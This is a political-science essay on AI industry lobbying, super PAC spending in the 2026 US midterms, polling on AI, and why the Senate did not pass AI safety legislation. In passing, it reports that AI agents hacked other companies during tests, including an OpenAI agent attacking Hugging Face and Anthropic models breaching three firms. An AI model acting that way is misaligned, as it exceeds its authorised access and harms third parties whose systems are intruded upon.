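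Lobbying totals don't include what donors pay to fund fellows, who can be more useful to a senator than a lobbyist because they are in the office every day and can help draft bills. But fellows work for the senator or committee chair, who can ignore their advice. The Commerce Committee approved bills on AI testing in 2024, but this doesn't show that fellows caused the approval, since the bills' sponsors had their own reasons to act.

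### The election groups of 2026

The largest sums went into super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited money on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. One of them, Leading the Future, began in August 2025 and supports a light national framework for AI. It said it raised $125 million that year, but NOTUS reported that its main committee's filing showed $50.3 million. OpenAI president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, and Andreessen Horowitz's two founders gave $50 million of that, or $12.5 million each.

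The network has a Democratic arm, Think Big, and a Republican arm, American Mission. A nonprofit called Build American AI can run issue ads without disclosing its donors, according to HR News' *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026).

Its main opponent, Public First Action, is a nonprofit tied to three super PACs. Carson leads it with Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to the group, saying it didn't want to "sit on the sidelines" (WYSU, 2026). A spokesman told CNBC that the group could use this money only to educate the public about AI policy (*What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections*, 2026). But a gift that pays for education frees other donors' money for elections, so the restriction matters less than it appears to.

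Public First Action had raised $80 million by the end of June, mostly from donors it doesn't name. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports that half came from Anthropic, which would be twice the amount the company announced. A smaller super PAC, Guardrails Alliance, started in June with support from current and former OpenAI employees, according to the Arizona Capitol Times (2026). Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reported that Guardrails Alliance had nearly $400,000 on hand that summer, while Leading the Future had roughly $31 million.

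| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Known major donors | The Brockmans, Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz | Anthropic |
| Total midterm spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Congressional candidates it backed | 48 | 17 |
| Candidates elected | 41 | 10 |

These results come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, a reprint of a Bloomberg story. UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections* cites a CNBC count of federal filings through 20 October that found less spending, about $34 million by Leading the Future and $39 million by groups favoring stronger safeguards. On either measure, the safety side spent more. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI Action, a nonprofit that favors regulation, told reporters that "all the money" was on the side of no regulation,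 which was untrue of the midterms but closer to the truth in early 2026.

The two groups' success rates are a poor measure of their influence. Leading the Future won 85% of its races partly because it backed many candidates in safe seats. Public First backed fewer such candidates and won 59%.

Their largest fight was over a House seat in Manhattan. Alex Bores, a state legislator who had helped write New York's frontier-model law, ran in the Democratic primary. Fortune (2026) reported that Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him and that groups favoring stronger safety rules spent $19 million for him. He lost to Micah Lasher, 39% to 35%. Lasher told the AI companies that he would not take his cues from either of them.

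The defeat also cost Leading the Future money. Brockman canceled plans to give another $25 million after OpenAI employees objected, and Ron Conway, the super PAC's only named Democratic donor, said he wouldn't give again. *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC* (Piper, 2026) argues that the attacks had increased Bores's support. Bores lost the day after the article appeared, which is evidence against calling the campaign a failure, but the campaign may still have made other attacks harder to finance.

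Leading the Future pledged $2 million for Republican Senate primaries in Louisiana, Montana and Oklahoma, according to Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* (2026). In September, it announced another $2 million for Senate races. Its most conspicuous failure was in South Carolina, where the network and a closely linked super PAC spent $4.8 million supporting Senator Darline Graham. She lost to Democrat Annie Andrews in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026).

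Most of the money had gone to primaries, where fewer people vote and advertising can help an unfamiliar candidate more. Al Olszewski, who lost a Republican House primary in Montana by 30 points, told the Los Angeles Times that he "got crushed" after a super PAC spent $877,000 helping his opponent. Most ads didn't mention AI, so a victory in such a race doesn't show that voters endorsed the donors' views on it. One ad praised an Oregon congresswoman for standing up to drug companies, according to the newspaper's *'I got crushed'* (2026).

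Winning candidates do not always follow their donors. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on ads supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, and he then supported state AI rules that its funders opposed. It also backed Jay Obernolte, who introduced the FRONTIER Act about two months later.

### What money can change, and when

Access is the benefit donors can most reliably expect. In a 2016 experiment, the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman worked with a political group that asked 191 congressional offices to meet campaign donors who lived in their districts. The group told only some offices, chosen at random, that these people were donors. Senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often when their offices had been told. The experiment didn't test whether the meetings changed any votes.

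Leaders of large AI companies can get meetings with legislators without making a donation, disclosed or undisclosed. In June 2026, Sam Altman presented OpenAI's plan for federal oversight to congressional leaders of both parties and to Bernie Sanders, Semafor reported. Companies also adjust their lobbying when control of Congress changes. After Democrats won Congress in November, Nvidia looked for Democratic lobbyists as its chief executive prepared to testify, according to Lau and colleagues.

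Access is especially valuable before a markup, when a lobbyist has to persuade only the committee chair that a testing requirement needs more study. Once senators start voting on amendments, the lobbyist has to persuade more of them, and in public.

Lobbyists can also supply the text of a bill. Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff argued in 2006 that lobbying works largely as a subsidy, in which lobbyists give information and labor to legislators who already agree with them. The New York Times reported in 2013 that Citigroup's recommendations appeared in more than 70 lines of an 85-line House bill on financial derivatives. Congress enacted a version of the bill the next year as part of a must-pass spending bill. With its draft AI bill, Anthropic similarly offered to save lawmakers work, but it wanted more regulation.

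Changes to a bill's text can turn an opponent into a supporter. Before signing New York's frontier-model law, Governor Kathy Hochul got legislators to weaken its reporting requirements and penalties. Leading the Future then supported the law but still spent millions against Bores, who had promoted the stronger version. Industry pressure probably influenced the changes, but Hochul also wanted to bring the law closer to California's.

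The threat of campaign spending can discourage a senator from even introducing a bill. Leading the Future copied this approach from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. In 2024, Fairshake helped defeat Sherrod Brown, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, and the following year Congress passed a law on digital currencies that the industry wanted. Sacha Haworth, who runs the Tech Oversight Project, said Leading the Future wanted to intimidate lawmakers into "not sticking their necks out" on AI safety, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*.

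Haworth's account of the motive is plausible, but a senator who stays quiet for this reason leaves no record. The threat is also weaker in the Senate than in the House, because only about a third of senators face voters in any election. After Graham's defeat, senators had less reason to think the industry's support could get them reelected. Brown won a Senate seat in November after campaigning on voters' unease about data centers.

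### Blocking a bill and passing one

Political scientists have long distinguished power over votes from power over the agenda. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued in 1962 that a group can exercise power by keeping an issue from reaching a decision. Such power is hard to measure because there are no votes to count.

The best-known broad study of lobbying's effects is *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), by Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues. They followed 98 issues that lobbyists were working on in Washington and found that policy hadn't changed on about 60% of them after four years. The side with more money won only slightly more often than chance would predict, while defenders of existing policy had a much clearer advantage.

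The finding suggests that money is more useful for protecting current policy than for replacing it. It doesn't show that money can keep an issue off the agenda, because the sample included only issues that lobbyists were already working on. Any issue that a powerful group had suppressed completely would have been left out.

Lobbyists opposing a bill would have this advantage even if both sides were equally persuasive, because they need to stop it at only one stage of the legislative process. Suppose a safety bill must get through a committee, the Senate floor, the House, final negotiations and the president, and that its opponents have a 30% chance of stopping it at each stage. If the chances are independent, the bill has only a 17% chance of becoming law.

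After the election, Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, said that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate" and gave this as a reason to form a broad coalition.

### When companies asked for a law

The defeat of the moratorium on state laws is good evidence that the industry's money can't easily win an unpopular public vote, but it is weak evidence about the money's influence on bills that never get a vote. OpenAI, Meta, Google and Andreessen Horowitz had all asked the Trump administration to override state laws in early 2025, and the Senate removed the moratorium 99 to 1. The companies were trying to change existing policy, which gave their opponents the advantage. Those opponents included governors, state legislators and attorneys general, who had influence of their own.

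Opposition from the largest AI companies can't explain why the Cantwell–Young bill of 2024 failed, because OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft had endorsed it. Its standards were voluntary, though, so the companies gave up little by endorsing it.

The companies have become more willing to accept binding rules since then. In early 2025 OpenAI wanted a "purely voluntary" national framework. By June 2026 it was recommending mandatory review of models and urging Congress to build on state laws, including a relatively strong one in Illinois. That brought it closer to Anthropic, which had supported the Illinois law too. Their remaining disagreements were mostly about the terms of a federal law, such as how it would treat stricter state rules.

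Their political allies also disagree less than their campaign ads suggest. Josh Vlasto, who helps run Leading the Future, told CNBC that he wanted a "broad, national, consistent framework". The two groups mainly disagree about whether a federal standard should override state laws, but Vlasto denied that his group opposed state laws, and Carson said overriding them would be acceptable if Congress passed comprehensive federal rules.

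A company that calls for federal rules in general commits itself to very little, because it can still object to every specific bill. Scott Wiener, the California legislator who wrote SB 1047 and won a House seat in November, told Obsolete that companies often tell states to leave an issue to Congress while making it impossible for Congress to act. Support for a specific bill is better evidence of a company's intentions. Anthropic has gone further than most companies in giving such support, though it also reportedly objected to parts of the bill that Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and John Thune were negotiating.

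Lobbying best explains changes late in the process, such as the removal of chip-export limits from the 2025 defense bill after Nvidia and White House officials opposed them. It may also have made it easier for Cruz not to schedule the Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill, though he already disliked that kind of regulation. Campaign money explains nothing before August 2025, when Leading the Future began. AI developers lobbied too little in 2023 for that to be a likely reason the Senate didn't act that year. The larger technology companies had enough money to influence senators then, but Microsoft used some of its access to endorse licensing.

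## Incidents, public opinion and the 2026 election

In 2023 neither AI developers nor voters put much pressure on senators. Most Americans already told pollsters that they worried about AI, but senators have little reason to act on a worry that doesn't affect how people vote. A series of incidents in 2026 brought the subject far more attention, and by November AI had become an election issue, although much of the anger was about data centers.

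### How a neglected problem gets attention

The political scientist John Kingdon interviewed federal officials and lobbyists to find out why Congress takes up some problems and ignores others. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he argued that a change in policy usually needs three things at once: people in government recognize a problem, someone has a workable proposal, and the politics are favorable, for example because an election has changed who is in charge. Kingdon called such a moment a policy window and warned that it usually closes quickly. He also distinguished the many subjects officials are paying attention to from the few they are about to decide on.

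Officials tend to notice problems through statistics, complaints about existing programs, or events such as a plane crash. Before 2026, catastrophic AI risk had produced none of these, so Kingdon's theory predicts that the subject would struggle to get noticed. The theory still allows for a law without a disaster, because a change in politics can also create an opportunity to pass one.

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones's *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993) puts more weight on how people describe a subject. They argued that Congress can follow only a few subjects closely, so it leaves the rest to specialists and the affected industry, often for years. Change then comes in bursts, when a less flattering description spreads and critics find a committee, court or state government willing to act on it. In one of their main examples, nuclear power, critics shifted the discussion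 from cheap energy to accidents and waste, and utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. The theory predicts that a risk that has not yet caused a disaster will be neglected for a long time, then receive a rush of attention that may be out of proportion to any new evidence.

Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) defines a focusing event as a sudden, rare event that does harm or suggests that greater harm is possible, and that the public and officials learn about at roughly the same time. Congress had argued about liability for oil spills for more than a decade when the Exxon Valdez ran aground in March 1989, and it passed a law 17 months later. Birkland also found that events matter more when an organized group has proposals ready. Such a group, mostly scientists and engineers, existed for earthquakes but not for hurricanes. His theory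 implies that a risk that hasn't caused a disaster is the least likely to get attention, though a frightening near miss might help if advocates were prepared for it.

All three theories are easier to apply afterward than in advance. A scholar can say that a window was open if Congress passes a law, or that it was too small if Congress doesn't. The theories are still useful for AI safety because they differ on whether serious harm must occur before an issue gets attention.

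### What people told pollsters

Polls on the pace of AI development go back to the year of the first Senate hearings. The results in the table come from Axios' *Americans distrust AI giants* (2023), TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition*, The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI*, Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) and the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

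| Date | Pollster and sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | AI Policy Institute and YouGov; 1,001 people | Slow AI development down, or speed it up? | 72% slow down, 8% speed up |
| June 2024 | AI Policy Institute; 1,040 people | Take "a careful controlled approach", or move as fast as possible to be first? | 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans chose the careful approach |
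| 2025 | Axios and Harris | Should companies get AI right even if that is slower, or advance quickly despite errors? | 77% get it right, 23% advance quickly |
| May 2026 | The Economist and YouGov | How fast is AI developing? | 71% too fast |
| September 2026 | AP and NORC; US adults | Is AI developing too fast, too slowly or about right? | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |

The wording of some of these questions favored caution. The AI Policy Institute advocates slower development, and its 2024 question described the careful approach as one that would keep dangerous tools from terrorists, which few people would reject. The Axios and Harris question contrasted getting AI right with making mistakes. But the Economist poll, which no advocacy group sponsored, produced nearly the same figure in 2026 as the institute's first poll had in 2023, so slanted wording can't explain all of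 the concern.

Those two figures are similar, so the polls show no surge in public concern that could explain why senators became so much more interested in AI safety in 2026. Large majorities already wanted slower development three years before most senators said anything about catastrophic risk. The questions differ too much to measure a trend precisely, and the drop from 71% in May to 64% in September doesn't show that people became less concerned after AI agents attacked a company.

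More people worried about AI than supported a particular remedy. In the 2023 poll, 86% of respondents believed that AI could accidentally cause a catastrophic event, though this may overstate their concern, since it is easy to agree that something "could" happen. Only 56% supported a federal agency to regulate AI, while 14% opposed it and 30% had no clear view. In a Fox News poll, 63% of registered voters doubted that the federal government could regulate AI properly, a share that had changed little since 2023. If a senator had proposed a new regulator, many worried voters would therefore have doubted that it could do its job.

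Public concern about AI often includes concern about jobs. In a CBS News (2026) poll of 2,064 adults in May, 65% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country. In the AP-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 adults said it was "extremely" or "very" important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Respondents could rate every goal as very important, so the poll doesn't show which one they would choose if Congress had time for only one. YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adult citizens to select every word that described their feelings about advances in AI, but choices such as "cautious" (54%) and "concerned" (47%) don't distinguish fear of extinction from fear of unemployment.

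### Holding an opinion and voting on it

People can tell a pollster that the government should regulate AI without giving anything up, so their support may reflect only a mild worry, which rarely decides a vote. Mountain Media News' *Most Americans want government to regulate artificial intelligence* reports on an April 2025 survey of 2,527 registered voters by Noble Predictive Insights. David Byler, the firm's head of research, said that people with ordinary jobs "don't lose anything by regulating AI", so even a mild worry is reason enough to support it.

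Political scientists use the word salience for how much an issue matters to people when they choose a candidate. Suppose 80% of a state's voters support an AI safety law, but only 2% would switch their vote to a senator who backs it. If another 3% would switch to the senator's opponent because they fear losing their data center jobs, supporting the law loses the senator a net percentage point of the vote. A senator who knows that most voters support the law can therefore still have good reason to avoid the subject.

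In 2026 AI still ranked well below the leading issues. The economy came first in a Pew Research Center survey, and clear majorities in both parties also considered the future of democracy very important (Hartig, 2026, *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*). The top issues in Gallup's October poll were the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran (Saad, 2026, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*). The economy and living costs also ranked well ahead of AI in an AP-NORC survey (EconoTimes, 2026, *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms*).

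The AP's poll of people who voted gave similar results. According to PBS News' *The economy and the state of democracy are voters’ top issues* (2026), about 4 in 10 said the economy was the most important issue facing the country and about 3 in 10 said the state of democracy, which leaves about 3 in 10 for all other issues combined.

Politicians can get a different impression from worried constituents. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, said that AI was consistently among the top issues for voters he met at home, "if not the top issue", according to LaCasse. However, people who seek out their congressman to talk about AI are not a random sample of his district, and Foster was arguing for a House committee on AI.

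Neither party had much to gain from the issue. In April 2026 Fox News asked 1,001 registered voters which party would handle AI better, and 51% said the Democrats and 46% the Republicans, a difference within the margin of error. By September 67% of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, but AP-NORC found that few thought either party had an advantage. Majority leaders usually prefer to spend floor time on subjects where voters trust their party more, so they have less reason to schedule an issue on which neither party is ahead, even though it may be easier to negotiate over.

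### What the incidents changed

The shift in Washington began before AI agents attacked anyone. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) dates it to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. Bullock noticed the change most in Trump administration officials, who had spent months dismissing national security risks from AI. In June the administration ordered its voluntary reviews and used export controls against Anthropic, which *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) called part of an unprecedented expansion of federal oversight. A demonstration of a model's abilities had been enough to move officials, which fits Baumgartner and Jones's theory better than Birkland's.

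The attack on Hugging Face in July only partly fits Birkland's definition of a focusing event. It was sudden and unusual, and it suggested that worse could happen. But nobody died, the known victims were technology companies, and the public learned the facts in stages. Lau and colleagues report that Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July before it knew who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI said that its own agent was responsible and that the company had deliberately left safeguards off for the test. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three companies because a test environment was connected to the internet.

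| Date in 2026 | Events | Senate activity |
|---|---|---|
| 16–21 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack; OpenAI accepts responsibility | Mark Warner introduces a bill on testing frontier models on 21 July |
| 28–30 July | More than 1,000 AI company employees ask for the option to buy time; Anthropic discloses three intrusions | Amy Klobuchar promises a bill with John Thune after the recess |
| 8–9 September | An Anthropic researcher resigns; OpenAI asks for mandatory federal rules | Senators from both parties call for legislation |
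| 12–14 September | Company heads call for slower development; Trump dismisses the danger | Thune supports guardrails for frontier models |
| 16–29 September | OpenAI and others sign Trump's voluntary accord | Two requests to pass safety bills fail; the bipartisan talks stall |
| 3 November | Democrats win both chambers | None until the lame-duck session |

Members of Congress responded quickly in July because they had proposals ready. House members introduced the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI's admission. Much of the FRONTIER Act's text came from a draft that its sponsors had published in June. The attack gave them a vivid argument for a remedy they had already chosen, as Kingdon and Birkland would both expect.

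However, when OpenAI accepted responsibility, there were only 33 working days left that year on which both chambers would meet, by Duball's count. Semafor's *Republicans punt Trump’s difficult agenda to fall* (2026) reported on 10 August that Thune hoped to take up cryptocurrency, college sports and perhaps a party-line spending bill in mid-September. It didn't list AI among his plans, although Thune was by then helping to write an AI safety bill.

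### Whether a resignation produced the Senate bill

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving the industry. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His posts drew nearly 76 million views within hours, according to International Business Times' *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction*. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, agreed with him and put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%.

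The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) claimed that the resignation had got three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate to work on the same bill, which years of hearings had failed to do. LaCasse claimed that the resignation had largely motivated the bill, relying on a Semafor report by Gold. But Gold wrote only that the warnings had "jolted awake" some lawmakers, and she described the bill as already in the works.

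The dates contradict the stronger claim, because the bill already had a subject and the support of the majority leader, Thune, before Coxon resigned. Klobuchar had promised the bill 40 days before the resignation. At about the same time, Thune said he had been working on it "for quite a while", according to CNA's *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings*. The Straits Times' longer version of the same Reuters story, *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers’ safety warnings*, adds that he said in July it would address "catastrophic risks".

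The talks may have broken down once by then. In mid-September WLRN described the bill as "revived", and according to the headline of Gold's 11 September article, disagreements had reemerged. The near-agreement that Newsquawk summarized is hard to date and may come from this earlier round of talks rather than from October.

Ted Cruz's part is less certain. Klobuchar mentioned only Thune on 30 July, and Cruz said on 9 September that he was working with both of them. He may have joined because of the resignation, or earlier without saying so. He called Coxon's posts "highly concerning" and recalled that Elon Musk had told him in 2025 that the chance of AI destroying humanity was 10–20%. Cruz spent much of that year trying to override state AI laws, so Musk's estimate hadn't been enough to change his priorities.

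The resignation's clearest effect was on senators who had said little about AI safety. Reuters reported a broader reaction than earlier warnings from AI company employees had drawn. Patty Murray, the senior Democrat on the Appropriations Committee, called for new rules, as did Mark Kelly of Arizona. The July letter, with more than 1,000 names, had produced no comparable response, so the attention in September didn't depend on how many insiders gave the warning. Coxon's warning was blunt, and it came after two months of news about AI agents breaking into other companies' systems.

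### A short window

On 12 September Dario Amodei published an essay calling for slower development, and company heads including Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed with it. Two days later Thune said of rules for frontier models that "guardrails there make sense to me" (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026, *Thune sees role for Congress on AI*). He had been working on a bill since at least July, so the essay can't have persuaded him that Congress should act, but it may have made his position easier to defend to colleagues who thought regulation would hurt American companies.

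The company heads' support didn't settle the senators' disagreements, which Gold had reported the day before the essay appeared. It also didn't persuade Trump, who found it implausible that industry leaders would ask for rules that could bankrupt them. Thune was more hopeful, saying that "the threats are real" and that Trump was "not really dug in" against guardrails (Kight, 2026, *Thune believes Trump is willing to listen on AI guardrails*).

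OpenAI's Chris Lehane used Kingdon's term on 9 September when he wrote that "the AI policy window is open, for now". A week later Everett and Gold reported that the window before the midterms was "essentially shut". In Kingdon's terms, AI safety was now among the subjects senators were paying attention to, but not among those they were about to decide. Senators recognized a problem and had several proposals, but the president opposed regulation, the negotiators disagreed, and members wanted to go home and campaign.

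### Data centers on the ballot

Democrats won the Senate 56 to 44 and at least 259 seats in the House. Lau and colleagues concluded that voters appeared to have given lawmakers a mandate on AI policy, but the most direct votes on the subject were about where companies may construct buildings.

The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* cites a count by Ballotpedia and CNBC of 41 local measures in 10 states on restricting data centers. Voters sided with the industry only once, in Harwood, North Dakota. Another tracker counted 33 restrictive measures passed or leading on election night, with about a dozen undecided. These results don't represent the whole country, because they come from places where opponents had organized well enough to force a vote, and 21 of the 41 measures were in Ohio. But national surveys also found that majorities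 opposed having a data center nearby.

People's stated reasons for opposing data centers had little to do with catastrophe. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* reports that 65% of 1,000 adults surveyed in August opposed data centers in their communities. Asked to explain the opposition in their own words, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility costs. Another 13% expressed general distrust of AI or its industry, and at least one of them wanted AI "proven safe" before wide use. Even this last group would include people thinking of job losses or deepfakes.

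The researchers also found that opponents of data centers were more likely to support Democrats, even after accounting for party and ideology. This doesn't prove that data centers changed many votes, because people may adopt the position of a candidate they already prefer. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported that most Republicans also opposed a data center in their area but still voted mainly for Republicans.

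### What the 56% figure measures

The election's most quoted AI statistic comes from an NBC News exit poll, in which 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, report that 23% said "crucial" and 33% said "major". They say the question was about data centers, while The Free Press Journal and Crowell & Moring say it covered both AI and data centers.

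If the question named both subjects, a "yes" doesn't show which one the voter meant. One voter might be angry about an electricity bill, another afraid of losing a job, and a third worried that AI will escape human control. A "yes" also doesn't show which side the voter took. A construction worker who wanted more data centers could call the issue crucial and vote Republican because of it. As a rough illustration, if 13% of those 56 in every 100 voters distrusted AI itself, the same share as in the August survey, they would make up about 7% of the electorate, and only some of them would have been thinking about catastrophe.

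In the AP Voter Poll of roughly 100,000 voters, about 9 in 10 called the cost of living a crucial or major factor, according to Boston 25 News' *Republicans were punished in the midterms for Trump's economic policies* (2026). About a quarter called AI crucial, and about 6 in 10 said it would do more to hurt society than to help it. The question didn't ask voters to rank issues, and they could call several crucial.

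AP's figure of a quarter is close to NBC's 23%, and CBS reported that data centers were a major factor for over half of voters. In 2025, one research company, SSRS, polled voters for ABC, AP, CBS, CNN, Fox and NBC, according to CBS News. If AP, NBC and CBS shared a survey again in 2026, their figures are not independent.

### How much public demand explains

Republican leaders acted on data centers when they thought the issue could lose them Jon Husted's Senate seat. Earlier in the year, the party's Senate campaign committee warned that data centers were an "anchor hanging around Husted's neck", according to Nazzaro and Frazin. Thune then gave Husted's data-center bill one of the last votes before the election. No senator is known to have been in similar danger for ignoring catastrophic risk, and Thune brought no AI safety bill to a vote.

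Low salience therefore explains much of the Senate's inaction on AI safety from 2023 to 2025. Senators could agree with the majority of Americans that AI was moving too fast and still do nothing about it, without an obvious loss of support at the next election. Low salience also helps explain why a dispute over testing or the powers of the Commerce Department could stop the talks in 2026, since few voters would punish the negotiators for failing to agree.

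Legislators can pass a law without public demand for it. Congress regularly passes measures that few voters have heard of, including the 2022 act on global catastrophic risk. California and New York adopted frontier-model laws in 2025 without an election fought over them. Because voters paid little attention, the decision was left to committee chairs, party leaders and sponsors, who could have chosen to act.

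Greater public pressure might not be enough either. AP reported that in the first week of December, a group called Irreplaceable began a seven-figure campaign, modeled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s, to halt frontier AI development. The freeze movement also asked Congress to prevent a catastrophe that hadn't happened. In 1982, voters approved a freeze in nine of the ten states that held referendums on it, and the House passed a nonbinding freeze resolution the following year, but the Senate rejected one.
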